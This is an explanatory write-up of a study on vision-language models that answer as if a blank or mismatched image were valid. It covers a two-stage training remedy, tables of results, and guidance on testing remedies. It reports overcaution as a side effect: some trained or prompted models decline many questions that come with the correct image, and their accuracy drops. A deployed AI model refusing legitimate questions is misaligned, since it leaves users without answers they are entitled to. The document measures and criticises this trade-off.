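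The paper's loss equation shows that ignoring the image raises a model's loss only by as much information as the image adds to what the question already reveals. Across the ten domains in the study, having the image improved accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, so in some domains a model could ignore it and be almost as accurate. The researchers also argue that ordinary training data never pair a question with a blank or unrelated image, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to one. They suggest that a model given such an image answers as if it had seen the kind that usually accompanies the question.

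Further training on ordinary examples made the problem worse. When given a blank or wrong image, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered development questions as if the image were valid 45% of the time. Training on questions with their correct images raised this rate to 96%. Short answers may explain much of the increase, because instructing the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 90%.

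The remedy has two stages. The first trains the part that passes image information to the language model to match each question with its own image rather than four others. The second trains the language model on each question four times, each with a different image: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain, and a wrong one from another domain. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to refuse otherwise. The researchers used 3,000 questions, which gave 12,000 examples.

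They trained ten open models, some several times, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The share of answers that treated a blank or wrong image as valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank: answered as if valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain: answered as if valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
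| Wrong, same domain: answered as if valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct: declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The language model that classified the replies overcounted failures, so the true failure rates are probably lower. Most of the images that still misled the tested model, such as another patient's X-ray, resembled the right one. These are the closest counterpart to a question with one changed detail. The study measured refusals rather than confidence, so it does not show whether the remaining answers were calibrated.

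### Judging a remedy

Testers should try a remedy on at least one type of alteration that was not used in training. In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with only correct and blank images. It then never treated a blank image as valid, but it still treated 92% of wrong images as valid. A test with blank images alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. Training also had to include altered images, because teaching the model to decline unanswerable text questions beside valid images left the overall rate at 77%.

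Training on difficult alterations transferred better than training on easy ones. Training with wrong images from the same domain reduced the rate for images from other domains to 5%, while training with images from other domains left the rate for same-domain images at 48%. For questions, this suggests training on small changes, such as a different verb, and holding out larger changes for one test. The tester should also hold out one type of small change, and keep every version of a question on the same side of the split so that the model can't recognise a test question from training.

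The remedy also needs testing on ordinary questions, since a system that declines every question makes no overconfident errors. In one training run, the open model InternVL3-8B treated only 3% of blank or wrong images as valid, the lowest rate among the models trained in two stages. But on questions with the correct image, it declined to answer 44%, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

The next table compares several remedies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the development questions. The image filter is SigLIP, a separate network that rejects images that don't match the question.

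| Remedy | Blank or wrong image treated as valid | Correct image declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Asking first whether the image is suitable | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Image filter | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Training in two stages | 6.0% | 29.2% |

Asking about the image first scores best in the first column, but it withholds most of the answers that users need. The filter and the training have almost equal results in both columns but differ in accuracy. When given the correct image, the original model answered 55% of questions correctly, compared with 45% after training and 38% with the filter.
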